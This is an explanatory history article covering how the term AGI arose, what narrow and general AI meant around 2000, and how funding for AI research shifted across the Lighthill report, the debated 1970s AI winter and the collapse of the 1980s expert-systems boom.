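# Skepticism about general AI around 2000, and the shortage of money and people blamed on it

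## What was general AI, and what was the rest of the field doing around 2000?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or recognizing a face. The name dates from 1955, when the mathematician John McCarthy and several colleagues wrote a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The roboticist Rodney Brooks considers the proposal ambitious. McCarthy wanted computers to use human language, and he thought "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have" was a bigger obstacle than slow machines.

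By 2000 most AI researchers had moved on to narrower problems. Several of the field's best-known members complained that hardly anyone was still trying to build a machine with general intelligence, and some of them blamed a shortage of money, students and jobs. Few researchers expected to see such a machine soon.

### General, narrow and human-level AI

General AI means a machine that can learn and solve problems across most domains, as people can. Nobody had one in 2000. Such a machine would, for example, run a single program that could learn bookkeeping from a manual, learn chess by playing it, and then plan a house move without anyone rewriting its code.

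Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, and the usual example is a chess program. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a book they edited in the early 2000s, Pennachin and Goertzel also give medical diagnosis, driving and theorem-proving as examples. They were campaigning for general AI but granted that some narrow programs were "extremely successful at what they do."

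Wang (2007), in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, says that a general system "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", though such a system can still fail. People are not completely general either. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most of us estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes in a familiar social setting. They say a general system should work outside any fixed domain, learn from its surroundings and its teachers, and get better at unfamiliar kinds of problem as it meets more of them.

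Human-level AI is AI that matches people at most mental work. The Stanford researcher Nils Nilsson turned this idea into a practical "employment test". He wanted systems that people could teach to do "any of the thousands of jobs that humans can perform" (quoted in *ai agi definitions timeline*). A machine that passed would have to be general, so many writers use "human-level AI" and "general AI" interchangeably. But the range of a machine's abilities is separate from their level. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), cites the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow. A machine with a ten-year-old's grasp of everything would be general but below the level of an adult.

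"Strong AI" is a different idea, although some authors have used the phrase for general AI. The philosopher John Searle introduced it as a name for the view that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, which he argued against. General AI is a claim only about what a machine can do, so someone could accept that a computer might one day do every office job in the world and still hold, with Searle, that it understood none of them. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean the opposite of "narrow AI". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, objected to this partly because Searle's meaning was already established in philosophy, and partly because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", an odd word for a program that could beat the world chess champion.

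### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland. Gubrud wrote it for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and materials atom by atom. Gubrud feared that self-copying factories and advanced AI would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. The paper defines advanced AGI as systems "that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can replace people in almost any industrial or military job. It adds that such systems need not be "conscious", which separates Gubrud's idea from Searle's.

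The term did not spread from there. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, and Cassio Pennachin, a software developer, were collecting chapters for a book on machines that could think as broadly as people. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. By this account Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". The phrase had the advantage of echoing "general intelligence", psychologists' name for what IQ tests measure.

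Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, remembers it differently. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) write that Voss, Goertzel and Legg coined the term together. Goertzel was less definite in a podcast interview (AI Podcast, *Origin of the term AGI*), where he said that either Legg or Voss had suggested it in an email discussion, and that perhaps both believed they had invented it. Pei Wang, another contributor, had wanted the word order "general artificial intelligence". TIME's profile of Legg credits Gubrud with the first use and Legg with arriving at the phrase independently in 2002.

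All of these accounts are recollections or rest on them, and none quotes the original emails. Goertzel's written account is the most specific, and he was the person who asked for suggestions, which slightly strengthens the case for Legg. But it dates the book's publication to 2005, when the book came out at the end of 2006, so its details deserve some caution. The accounts agree that the name came from a small circle of people who already knew one another and wanted to set their work apart from the rest of AI.

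In the early 2000s, "AGI" roughly matched the definition Wang and Goertzel later gave in their introduction to a volume on the subject: research into intelligence that serves many purposes, is not limited to a few kinds of problem, and can carry over to areas quite new to it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, says that many people now use the term for machines far beyond human ability, or for conscious machines.

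### How AI programs worked

From the 1960s to the 1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI. A symbolic program stores knowledge as statements in a formal language and applies explicit rules of logic to them. Given that all whales are mammals and that Moby is a whale, it can infer that Moby is a mammal and show the steps.

Expert systems were the main commercial product of this approach. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as if-then rules ("if the engine turns over but will not start, check the fuel"), which the program chained together. Companies spent heavily on these systems in the 1980s, but the boom collapsed into an AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest in AI research. Much the same technique carried on in the 1990s as "business logic", according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

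A neural network learns from examples instead of using such rules. It consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and training adjusts the strength of each connection until the network gives the right answers. The idea goes back to 1943, but it fell out of favor after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognize. A method for training networks with more layers became widely known in 1986, and research revived, largely outside the leading AI laboratories.

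AI researchers also turned to probability and statistics in the 1990s. Early symbolic programs mostly treated a statement as true or false. In the 1980s Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked out how a program could instead assign statements different degrees of confidence and revise them as evidence came in, using what he called Bayesian networks. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gave probability a prominent place and soon became the standard text for undergraduates around the world.

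### What AI could do around 2000

The most famous achievement came in May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. *Playing the Wrong Game*, an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, puts the audience in the millions and the machine's weight at 1.4 tons. Deep Blue belonged to the older tradition, and Voss and Jovanović class it with the systems whose data and methods people had largely crafted by hand.

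Dictation software came out of the statistical camp, and it showed how far a program could get without understanding anything. Many researchers had assumed that a machine would need knowledge of the world to make sense of a sentence. A favorite example was the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", which look alike but have different grammar. A reader has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not to interpret them correctly. In the 1970s a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek tried a cruder method. Their computer calculated from a large body of text how likely each word was to follow another, and used those odds to choose between words that sounded alike. After "a cup of", for instance, "tea" is much more likely than "key".

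That took a great deal of text, which was hard to find before the Web. IBM got most of it from about 100 million words of legal documents that it had typed into computers while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed all night to process a sentence. Computers got faster and cheaper, and Haigh writes that by the end of the 1990s Dragon NaturallySpeaking was producing usable transcripts of continuous speech on home computers.

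Neural networks succeeded at reading handwritten numbers. Researchers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, began this work in the mid-1980s with training data from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built the technology into commercial check-reading machines. Two of the system's creators, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks.

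None of these systems was general. Deep Blue could not have learned to read checks, and the check reader could not have learned to take dictation. People had chosen each program's task, the form of its input and what counted as a right answer, and the program worked only within those limits. Programs were specialized even within a single subject. Pennachin and Goertzel observed that some programs were good at chess and others at checking proofs in particular kinds of logic, but none was good at logical and mathematical reasoning as a whole.

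Voss and Jovanović distinguish narrow from general AI by whose intelligence solves the problem. In narrow AI, they argue, the programmer works out the solution and the machine carries it out. That describes Deep Blue well, but it fits the check reader less well, since nobody wrote rules for telling a 3 from an 8 and the network learned to do it from examples. Although the finished check reader was narrow, engineers could train another network in much the same way on different material. Hinton and two students did this with speech at Microsoft in 2009, and within months they had matched a system that the company had been developing for over a decade. Few people in 2000 saw neural networks as a route to general AI, but counting only the projects that openly aimed at general intelligence leaves out this kind of work.

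Some researchers had tried to build general systems directly. The General Problem Solver, an early symbolic program, broke a goal into smaller goals until each was easy enough to reach by a simple rule of thumb. It solved puzzles but learned nothing from solving them. Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s, was meant to acquire common sense from trained staff, who typed it in one logical statement at a time. Pennachin and Goertzel thought the resulting store of knowledge might one day be useful to a general system, but that it covered only a small part of what a mind needs.

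### Who paid, and on what terms

Two federal agencies are central to the American part of this history. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department (known as ARPA before 1972), was for a long time the largest funder of American AI. Its program managers pick problems that matter to the military and pay universities and companies to work on them. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main civilian funder of university research. Professors seeking NSF money usually propose the projects themselves, other scientists review the proposals, and the successful ones get a grant, typically for a few years.

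AI researchers founded AAAI, their main American association, in 1979 to hold conferences and publish research. It was also where they discussed the state of their field. According to Haigh, combined attendance at AI conferences, a rough measure of the field's health, peaked in 1986, fell sharply and reached its lowest point around 1999, close to when the complaints about general AI were made.

The terms of funding can matter as much as the amount. With open-ended support, an agency funds a laboratory for several years and lets its director decide what to study, so the director can keep a student on a problem that may take ten years or never be solved. A grant or contract with set deliverables pays for specified work. For example, an agency might ask for a program that recognizes 5,000 spoken words with fewer than one error in twenty, to be demonstrated in two years. Both sides can tell whether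 the laboratory has delivered, and a laboratory that fails may lose its next contract.

Terms like these suit narrow AI, where progress is easy to measure, but are awkward for general AI. Researchers in 2000 had no agreed test for partial progress toward general intelligence, and an early general system would probably have performed worse than a specialized one at any particular task. So an agency could reduce general AI work without cutting its AI spending, by changing what it required in return for funding.

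AI funding is hard to trace because organizations labeled similar work differently. In the 1970s, ARPA counted its speech recognition program as AI, but IBM did not consider the work of Jelinek's group on the same problem to be AI.

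## Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

By the usual account, AI went through its first winter from about 1974 to 1980. That account begins with a 1966 report on machine translation, followed by an American law tying military research to military needs, a hostile British report in 1973, and finally DARPA's cuts to its AI contracts. The term "AI winter" dates from 1984, when speakers at AAAI's annual meeting warned that the boom then under way could end in disaster. Writers later applied it to the 1970s as well.

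In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the field as a whole kept growing, though he allows that a few leading laboratories may have suffered.

### ALPAC and machine translation

Machine translation, the use of computers to translate between human languages, attracted military money early because the US government wanted to read Russian documents quickly. In 1964 the government appointed seven scientists to the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the work. John Pierce of Bell Labs chaired the committee, and the Defense Department, the NSF and the CIA sponsored it. The committee concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding for machine translation dried up. The committee had asked for more basic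 research in computational linguistics and better tools for human translators, not an end to all research on computers and language.

Donald Michie, whose own AI laboratory in Edinburgh lost funding a few years later, thought ALPAC had done its job properly. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) pointed out that Pierce knew the technical area well. Researchers could therefore trust that the committee had considered its verdict carefully, whether or not the verdict was right.

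1966 is an odd date for the start of an AI winter, though. One application lost its funding, but ARPA was paying generously for the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford in those years, which people usually describe as the field's golden age.

### The limits on military research

In the 1960s ARPA funded well-connected research groups without formal competition or asking for specific results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He sent MIT a great deal of money and later returned to run Project MAC, the ARPA-funded program that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. Haigh says this might seem "a little too cozy" today, but that the same approach produced computer graphics and the beginnings of the Internet.

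Haigh writes that Congress restricted ARPA in 1973, out of concern that the military had too much power over university research. But the restriction was enacted earlier, in Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (November 19, 1969). It barred the whole Defense Department, not just ARPA, from spending that year's research money on any project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, welcomed the restriction and complained that the department had spent $400 million in a year on research with no military mission. Physics Today reported in 1970 that defense officials disputed this description, saying that much of the research had current or potential military uses.

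The strict test applied to only one year's funding. In October 1970, section 204 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and left the Secretary of Defense to judge whether a project had one. Congress also declared that basic research needed more government support and that a larger share should come through the NSF. The original limit therefore dates from 1969, and by 1973 the milder rule had been in force for more than two years.

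At Mansfield's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, checked what the Pentagon had done about the 1969 law. According to GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. About 220 of these had money from that year's budget, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2% of the research funds available. One of the disqualified projects was a 14-year-old Navy study of tooth decay, which officials dropped because most sailors did not serve long enough for it to matter.

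ARPA disqualified no projects under the new law. Its director told a House committee that he and his deputy had already reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968, and had pushed the agency toward research that could make a large military difference. The law mainly forced them to put each project's relevance in writing. GAO's auditors suspected that ARPA was interpreting the law too loosely. For example, they questioned a $9.6 million plan to build computer tools for behavioral scientists, which seemed to them to be the NSF's responsibility.

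The 1969 law therefore cannot have ended any ARPA support for AI in its first year. Its effect was probably slower. From January 1970 the director wanted every request for a new or extended project to include an explanation of its value to defense, which was probably harder to give for general AI than for narrow work. Haigh agrees that DARPA money came with more conditions as the NSF took over basic research. But the change began inside ARPA, two years before Congress acted.

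### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council was the main source of public money for research in British universities. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for work on fluids, to look into AI. Lighthill had no background in AI. He spent about two months reading and talking to researchers, and in July 1972 he delivered what he called a "highly personal view". The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his view and comments from four other scientists, including Michie.

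Lighthill sorted AI research into categories A, B and C. "A" stood for advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people at specific tasks such as reading printed characters. "C" stood for computer-based research on the central nervous system, which used programs to test theories about brains and minds. "B" stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". These robots imitated some group of human abilities, such as using language, coordinating hand and eye or solving everyday problems, but did no useful job. They usually worked in a tiny artificial world, such as a table with colored blocks. Category B came closest to general AI.

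Lighthill found respectable but disappointing results in A and C. He judged B much more harshly, and doubted that AI was a coherent field if B could not connect the other two. Letters from respected scientists had not reassured him. One raised the possibility of an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s, and he thought such forecasts invited comparison with earlier ones that had failed.

Lighthill's main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities grows as a problem gets larger. Suppose a program has ten options at every step. Looking ten steps ahead means examining 10 billion sequences, and a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further. Lighthill argued that programs avoided this problem when their designers supplied "a large quantity of detailed knowledge about the problem domain". His example was DENDRAL, which worked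 out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements and relied on chemists' knowledge of how particular molecules behave. Much of the expert systems industry later rested on the same observation that specialized methods worked well where general ones did badly, so it is hard to dismiss this part of the report as an outsider's mistake.

The weaker part was the recommendation Lighthill drew from his three categories. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist and one of the commentators, thought "B" should stand for "basic" research and that the council should nurture it. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, took the report's purpose to be helping the council decide which AI projects to support. He wrote that anyone who took the categories seriously would find that "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

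The clearest loss was FREDDY, a robot at Edinburgh that used a camera and a mechanical hand to assemble simple objects. According to Michie, the project ended in February 1973, two months before the *Lighthill Report* came out, although officials had already been circulating the report privately. Michie also says that the council's own computing committee had recommended more money for machine intelligence in June 1972, and that young researchers went abroad because they had no funding at home. These events had harmed Michie, and he was writing 17 years later, but an introduction to the online edition of the report also describes a loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The next large program followed a meeting in September 1982. Its organizers called the subject "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", which Michie believed was a way to avoid the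 words "artificial intelligence".

### Was Lighthill's report independent?

The historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's and Michie's papers. His *What is science for?* (2020) argues that the Science Research Council gave Lighthill "a preliminary steer" before he began what looked like an independent inquiry. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) accepts this and calls the steer quite strong. Haigh makes a stronger claim than Agar does in summarizing his study, stating that the council wanted the report for "the specific intent of justifying the withdrawal of funding" from Michie's laboratory.

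Agar also finds a motive unrelated to the council. Throughout his career, Lighthill believed that the best research stayed close to practical problems, and he had said so about mathematics and aircraft engineering long before anyone asked him about AI. Category B research seemed to him to have lost touch with such problems. This was a little unfair to Michie, who liked projects with industrial uses and had helped start a company selling the laboratory's software.

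Local quarrels also played a part. Edinburgh's AI groups did a lot of research, taught little and got plenty of publicity, which annoyed departments with heavy teaching loads. In 1982 Lighthill told the council's new chairman that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". But a review for the council the previous month had recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that Lighthill was overstating how much his report had helped.

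Agar also noticed in the papers that Michie, in a survey of British computing in 1964, had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge with a question mark between them. Lighthill's map of AI resembles this drawing so closely that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken it, directly or indirectly, from Michie, whose laboratory was damaged by Lighthill's report.

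The British slump therefore seems real, but specific to Britain's circumstances. A funding council that had doubts about one expensive laboratory found a critic whose general views supported them. Because Britain had few AI groups and one main funder, this was enough to do serious harm.

### DARPA's cuts

Lighthill's doubts are usually said to have spread to the United States. American researchers did notice them. In May 1973 Nils Nilsson and ten others, from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, wrote to Flowers about the report. But Haigh considers it unclear whether DARPA's managers acted on it, because the report coincided with wider changes in how the US government supported science, and ARPA had begun turning toward military relevance about five years earlier.

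The best-known story of a cut concerns speech recognition. In 1971 ARPA (later DARPA) began a five-year program to build systems that could understand spoken sentences. The story is that the agency hoped for something a pilot could talk to, felt cheated when researchers at Carnegie Mellon produced a system that understood words only in a particular order, and canceled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974. That date is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record, because Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems when the program finished in 1976. One of them, HARPY, came closest to meeting the original goals, largely because its designers had built in so much information about what a speaker might say. The claim that DARPA canceled the work in 1974 is therefore too simple. The agency may have cut part of the work early or refused to renew it.

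Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was a student at Stanford in the 1970s, gave Daniel Crevier a more personal account for Crevier's 1993 history of AI. He blamed his colleagues for promising too much in their first proposals. They felt unable to promise less in the next ones, so the promises grew while the results fell further behind. He recalled talk at DARPA of teaching some of these people a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. His account is good evidence that researchers at the big laboratories felt punished, but weaker evidence of what DARPA spent, because he was recalling what officials had said about 20 years earlier.

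### Haigh's figures

If AI as a whole went into a slump after 1973, one would expect people to leave it. Haigh looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the computing society ACM and the main place for sharing AI news and summaries of research during the 1970s. It had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. Taking that as five years, the annual growth rate was

(3,500 ÷ 1,241)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.23,

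or about 23% a year. SIGART had roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, which is about 19% a year, so it grew faster during the supposed winter than before it. ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, or under 5% a year. By the end of that period one ACM member in 11 belonged to SIGART. From the same figures, the share in 1969 can have been no more than about one in 40.

That is a large change, and general enthusiasm for computers cannot explain it, because that enthusiasm affected ACM's other members too. Haigh's second piece of evidence is much weaker. In Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts words in a large collection of books, "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. But the term's growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, when laboratories had plenty of money, so mentions in print are a poor guide to funding. The count also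 includes books by AI's critics, who had to use the term as often as its supporters did.

Conference attendance grew, as membership did. About ten pioneers attended the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Haigh takes this comparison from Pamela McCorduck's history of the field. With figures for only those two years, we can't tell whether attendance dipped in between, such as in 1975.

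AI was also becoming an established university subject. Haigh, in the 2023 lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. Publishers bring out textbooks when enough people are teaching a course to buy them. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, so the people writing the textbooks still came from the same few places even as the subject spread to new ones.

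None of these figures measures income. Anyone could join SIGART for the price of a subscription, and the group's bulletin later listed, as one of the field's three main components, a "diffuse set of researchers and developers in other fields" who merely thought AI might be relevant to them. If a laboratory lost half its budget but its graduates took jobs elsewhere and kept paying their dues, SIGART's membership would not fall. Haigh presents the figures only as a first step and says he suspects that enrollments, researcher numbers and publications would show a similar pattern.

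His column also contains a sign that AI had lost some standing within computer science. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award were AI specialists. After Allen Newell and Herbert Simon shared the prize in 1975, no AI specialist won it for another 19 years, while nine theorists did. Awards often honor work done long before, so this gap does not show that AI slumped in the 1970s, but it is hard to reconcile with uninterrupted success.

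### Why the story took hold

For a long time, most of the people who wrote AI's history had worked in the field. Agar remarked in 2020 on the surprising lack of general histories of AI by professional historians of science, who had produced narrower studies of subjects such as computer chess or Cold War research. Nilsson, who published a long history in 2010, had worked at two of the leading American centers and had signed the 1973 letter to Flowers. Michael Wooldridge, another AI researcher, set out to tell "the story of AI through failed ideas". Haigh observes that Nilsson, Wooldridge and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden all arranged their histories around changes in government funding. This is unusual for scientists, who tend to write about discoveries and leave funding to historians.

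ARPA had made its large, informal awards to only a few institutions, and a change in terms hurt those institutions most. Their researchers and former students, as Haigh points out, were also the most likely to give the big conference talks and publish their recollections. As a result, others in the field came to remember the decade largely as they did. Someone who began teaching AI at a smaller university in 1975 had never had such an award to lose and was less likely to publish a memoir.

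Accounts of the period also seem to depend on when they were written. McCorduck's book came out in 1979, in the middle of the supposed winter, and the passage Haigh uses describes a field that had grown far beyond its founders, though the same few laboratories still dominated it. Crevier wrote after the collapse of the late 1980s, when researchers had the phrase "AI winter" and a new reason to look for earlier ones. Michie was applying the phrase to Britain by 1990. Haigh thinks the idea of a worldwide winter with fixed dates comes more from online summaries than from scholarly histories.

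Haigh's evidence rules out a general collapse of AI in the 1970s, but it is much weaker evidence that work on general AI was safe. The British cuts fell on category B, and in the United States the laboratories that lost their freedom were the ones that had been able to spend years on a problem without promising a result. Many of SIGART's new members in 1978 may have been building programs that each did a single job, as both Lighthill and DARPA had been asking.

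## Why did the 1980s boom collapse, and how long did the slump last?

In the early 1980s governments and companies began spending heavily on AI, mainly on expert systems. By the early 1990s much of the new industry had collapsed and DARPA had cut its AI research. Haigh denies that AI had a winter in the 1970s but accepts that it had one after the 1980s boom. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, he calls it a "two-decade slump", which would put the complaints about general AI around 2000 in the middle of it. Other writers think the slump ended in the 1990s.

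### Who paid for the boom

Much of the government money was a response to Japan. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and the leading promoter of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Feigenbaum was not neutral, since he had co-founded three companies in the field, but his campaign worked. Britain started the £350 million Alvey program, and Europe started a joint program called ESPRIT. American companies formed a research consortium, MCC, which paid for Lenat's Cyc project.

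DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion, including spending on chips and faster computers as well as AI. By 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions, half of them in industry and half in universities and government laboratories. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote a history of the program, say its planners had in mind a machine that would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". DARPA promised Congress more practical results, namely direct military uses, with a self-driving vehicle as one of the tests. It assumed that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers got faster. The program would therefore be judged by whether a vehicle could stay on a road, even though its distant goal was something close to general AI.

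Companies were spending money on AI too. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives the usual estimate of about $1 billion for 1985 alone. Most of it went to companies' own AI departments, and the rest supported a new industry. Some startups sold "shells", expert systems without the rules, so that customers could add their own. Feigenbaum's group had made one by removing the medical knowledge from a program that diagnosed blood infections. Other startups sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

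Peter Hart's career shows how people followed the money. Hart had worked on a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute until its ARPA funding ran out. He then made his name with an expert system for geologists, ran an AI laboratory for the oil services company Schlumberger, and in 1983 started an expert systems company with a former colleague. He remembered new companies of this kind appearing "at the rate of what seemed like one a week".

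### XCON, the system everyone cited

People usually cited XCON, also known as R1, as proof that expert systems were profitable. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to check orders for its VAX computers. Customers chose from many parts, and some orders combined parts that would not work together or left out something essential. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which caused a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate the job had failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University visited DEC and proposed a program based on rules. A rule might add the right cable whenever an order included a disk drive without one. His contact at DEC was interested but not convinced enough to fund it, so McDermott offered to build a simple prototype first.

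Stephen Polit, writing from inside DEC in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), reported that the company received the program in 1980 with about 750 rules. (Haigh gives 480, probably because he counts only the rules about configuring computers.) DEC then discovered that someone had to keep correcting the rules and adding new ones for each new product. Most of the group it assigned to this job were engineers who knew little about AI, and none knew the language the program was written in. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could maintain the program alone.

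XCON had 2,500 rules by 1984 and 6,200 by 1987, and about half of them changed every year. By then DEC was developing a new programming language to make the rules easier for its staff to change. It had also set up its own program to train people to maintain expert systems, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit, writing years before the boom ended, thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system.

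By 1989, 59 technical staff were maintaining DEC's expert systems, including XCON, the best known. Haigh takes this figure from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a ten-year retrospective by members of DEC's own team. Whether the staff were worth the expense depends on how much the systems saved, and the published figures differ widely. According to Haigh, DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts XCON's savings at $25 million a year, and adds that by 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. Another common figure is $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year.

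These differences affect whether the systems were worth the money. If each of the 59 people cost DEC $100,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is only a guess, the total would have been $5.9 million a year. That would be a bargain if the systems saved $40 million a year, but close to break-even if they saved $7 million. DEC also had a reason to publicize the higher figure, because it sold computers to AI laboratories and hoped to sell AI software as well.

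Even if the highest figure is right, few companies could copy DEC, which had thousands of similar orders to check and could share its specialists among several systems. A company with one expert system and a smaller problem would still have needed people who could maintain it, and by the mid-1980s such people were scarce and expensive.

Polit also noticed that the way DEC funded one of its AI groups favored quick results over longer projects that might have been useful for a wider range of problems. The group had two years of funding, after which it was supposed to support itself by doing projects for other departments.

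### The 1984 panel

AI researchers discussed the danger of a collapse while the boom was still growing. At AAAI's annual meeting in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University introduced a panel on whether people expected too much of the field. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), but later accounts often get the speakers wrong. Some credit the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, and others to Schank and John McDermott, the designer of XCON. Minsky was not on the panel, and John McDermott, who was, argued against the warning. Writers have probably confused him with Drew McDermott.

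Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles did not work. The Fifth Generation project would go nowhere, and the Japanese government would then get out of computing. Every startup would fail, large companies would lose interest, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said "some" already called this the "AI Winter", a play on the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He did not think the scenario was likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

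Schank, also from Yale, was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book or two, and this concerned him, though he did not care what newspapers wrote about AI. When those groups disappointed their employers, he expected the companies' presidents to complain to the top of the Defense Department.

John McDermott thought disappointment would do less harm. Customers might wrongly believe, for example, that every project would succeed or that an expert system would never make an error, but he could not see why learning the truth would make them stop paying. They would still have some useful programs and would know more about the technology. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than his own, he named several but admitted he did not know how much their owners used them.

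Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. An audience member reminded him that the agency had cut its speech research in the 1970s. Ohlander thought the chances of this happening again were "nil". He had not been at DARPA at the time, but he understood from people who knew about the cut that most of the agency's AI program had survived it. His secondhand account fits Haigh's view that the 1970s slump was limited.

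Schank also complained that fewer and fewer people were working on hard problems and more and more on applications, which bears more directly on general AI. Ten years earlier he had told a colleague that he could solve certain hard problems in ten years, and now he doubted that fifty would be enough. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more money for scientific research than researchers to spend it on. By Schank's account, basic AI research was short of people even when money was plentiful, because companies offered easier and more attractive work. A shortage of money therefore cannot have been the only reason researchers left the hard problems.

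### What actually happened

Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening "just as described". That is broadly right, but some of McDermott's scenario came true late or incompletely.

At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its main attempt to build an autonomous land vehicle. Jack Schwartz, who took charge of the agency's computing office that year, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and made deep cuts in AI research. DARPA's leaders turned to high-performance computing, very fast machines for numerical work, while the Reagan administration was also cutting budgets. But the work on speech recognition had gone well, and a related vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon helped later work on driverless cars. Strategic Computing also paid for DART, a program that planned military transport and supplies during the 1991 Gulf War. Its admirers say that by 1995 it had saved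 as much as DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. These were all successes in narrow AI, and Strategic Computing never came close to the thinking machine its planners had imagined.

The Fifth Generation project ended in June 1992 without meeting the goals of 1981, three years later than in McDermott's scenario.

The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in roughly a year. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had far more customers, and by 1987 they could run Lisp well enough that few buyers needed a special machine. DARPA had expected faster computers to help AI, but they ruined this part of the AI industry. Most of the Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s.

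The companies that sold shells lasted longer. Senator traces several of them. Carnegie Group, which John McDermott had founded, was independent until a British firm bought it in 1998. Inference Corporation was sold in 1999, and Teknowledge survived into the 2000s. But selling shells was never a good business, because the most expensive part of building an expert system was collecting the specialist knowledge, and a shell left that to the customer.

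Expert systems also had technical faults that better management would not have fixed. They became unreliable near the limits of their knowledge bases, lacked common sense, and could not learn. Senator adds that they often dealt with only a small part of a person's job. A program that diagnoses diseases saves a doctor little time if the doctor spends most of the day on other things.

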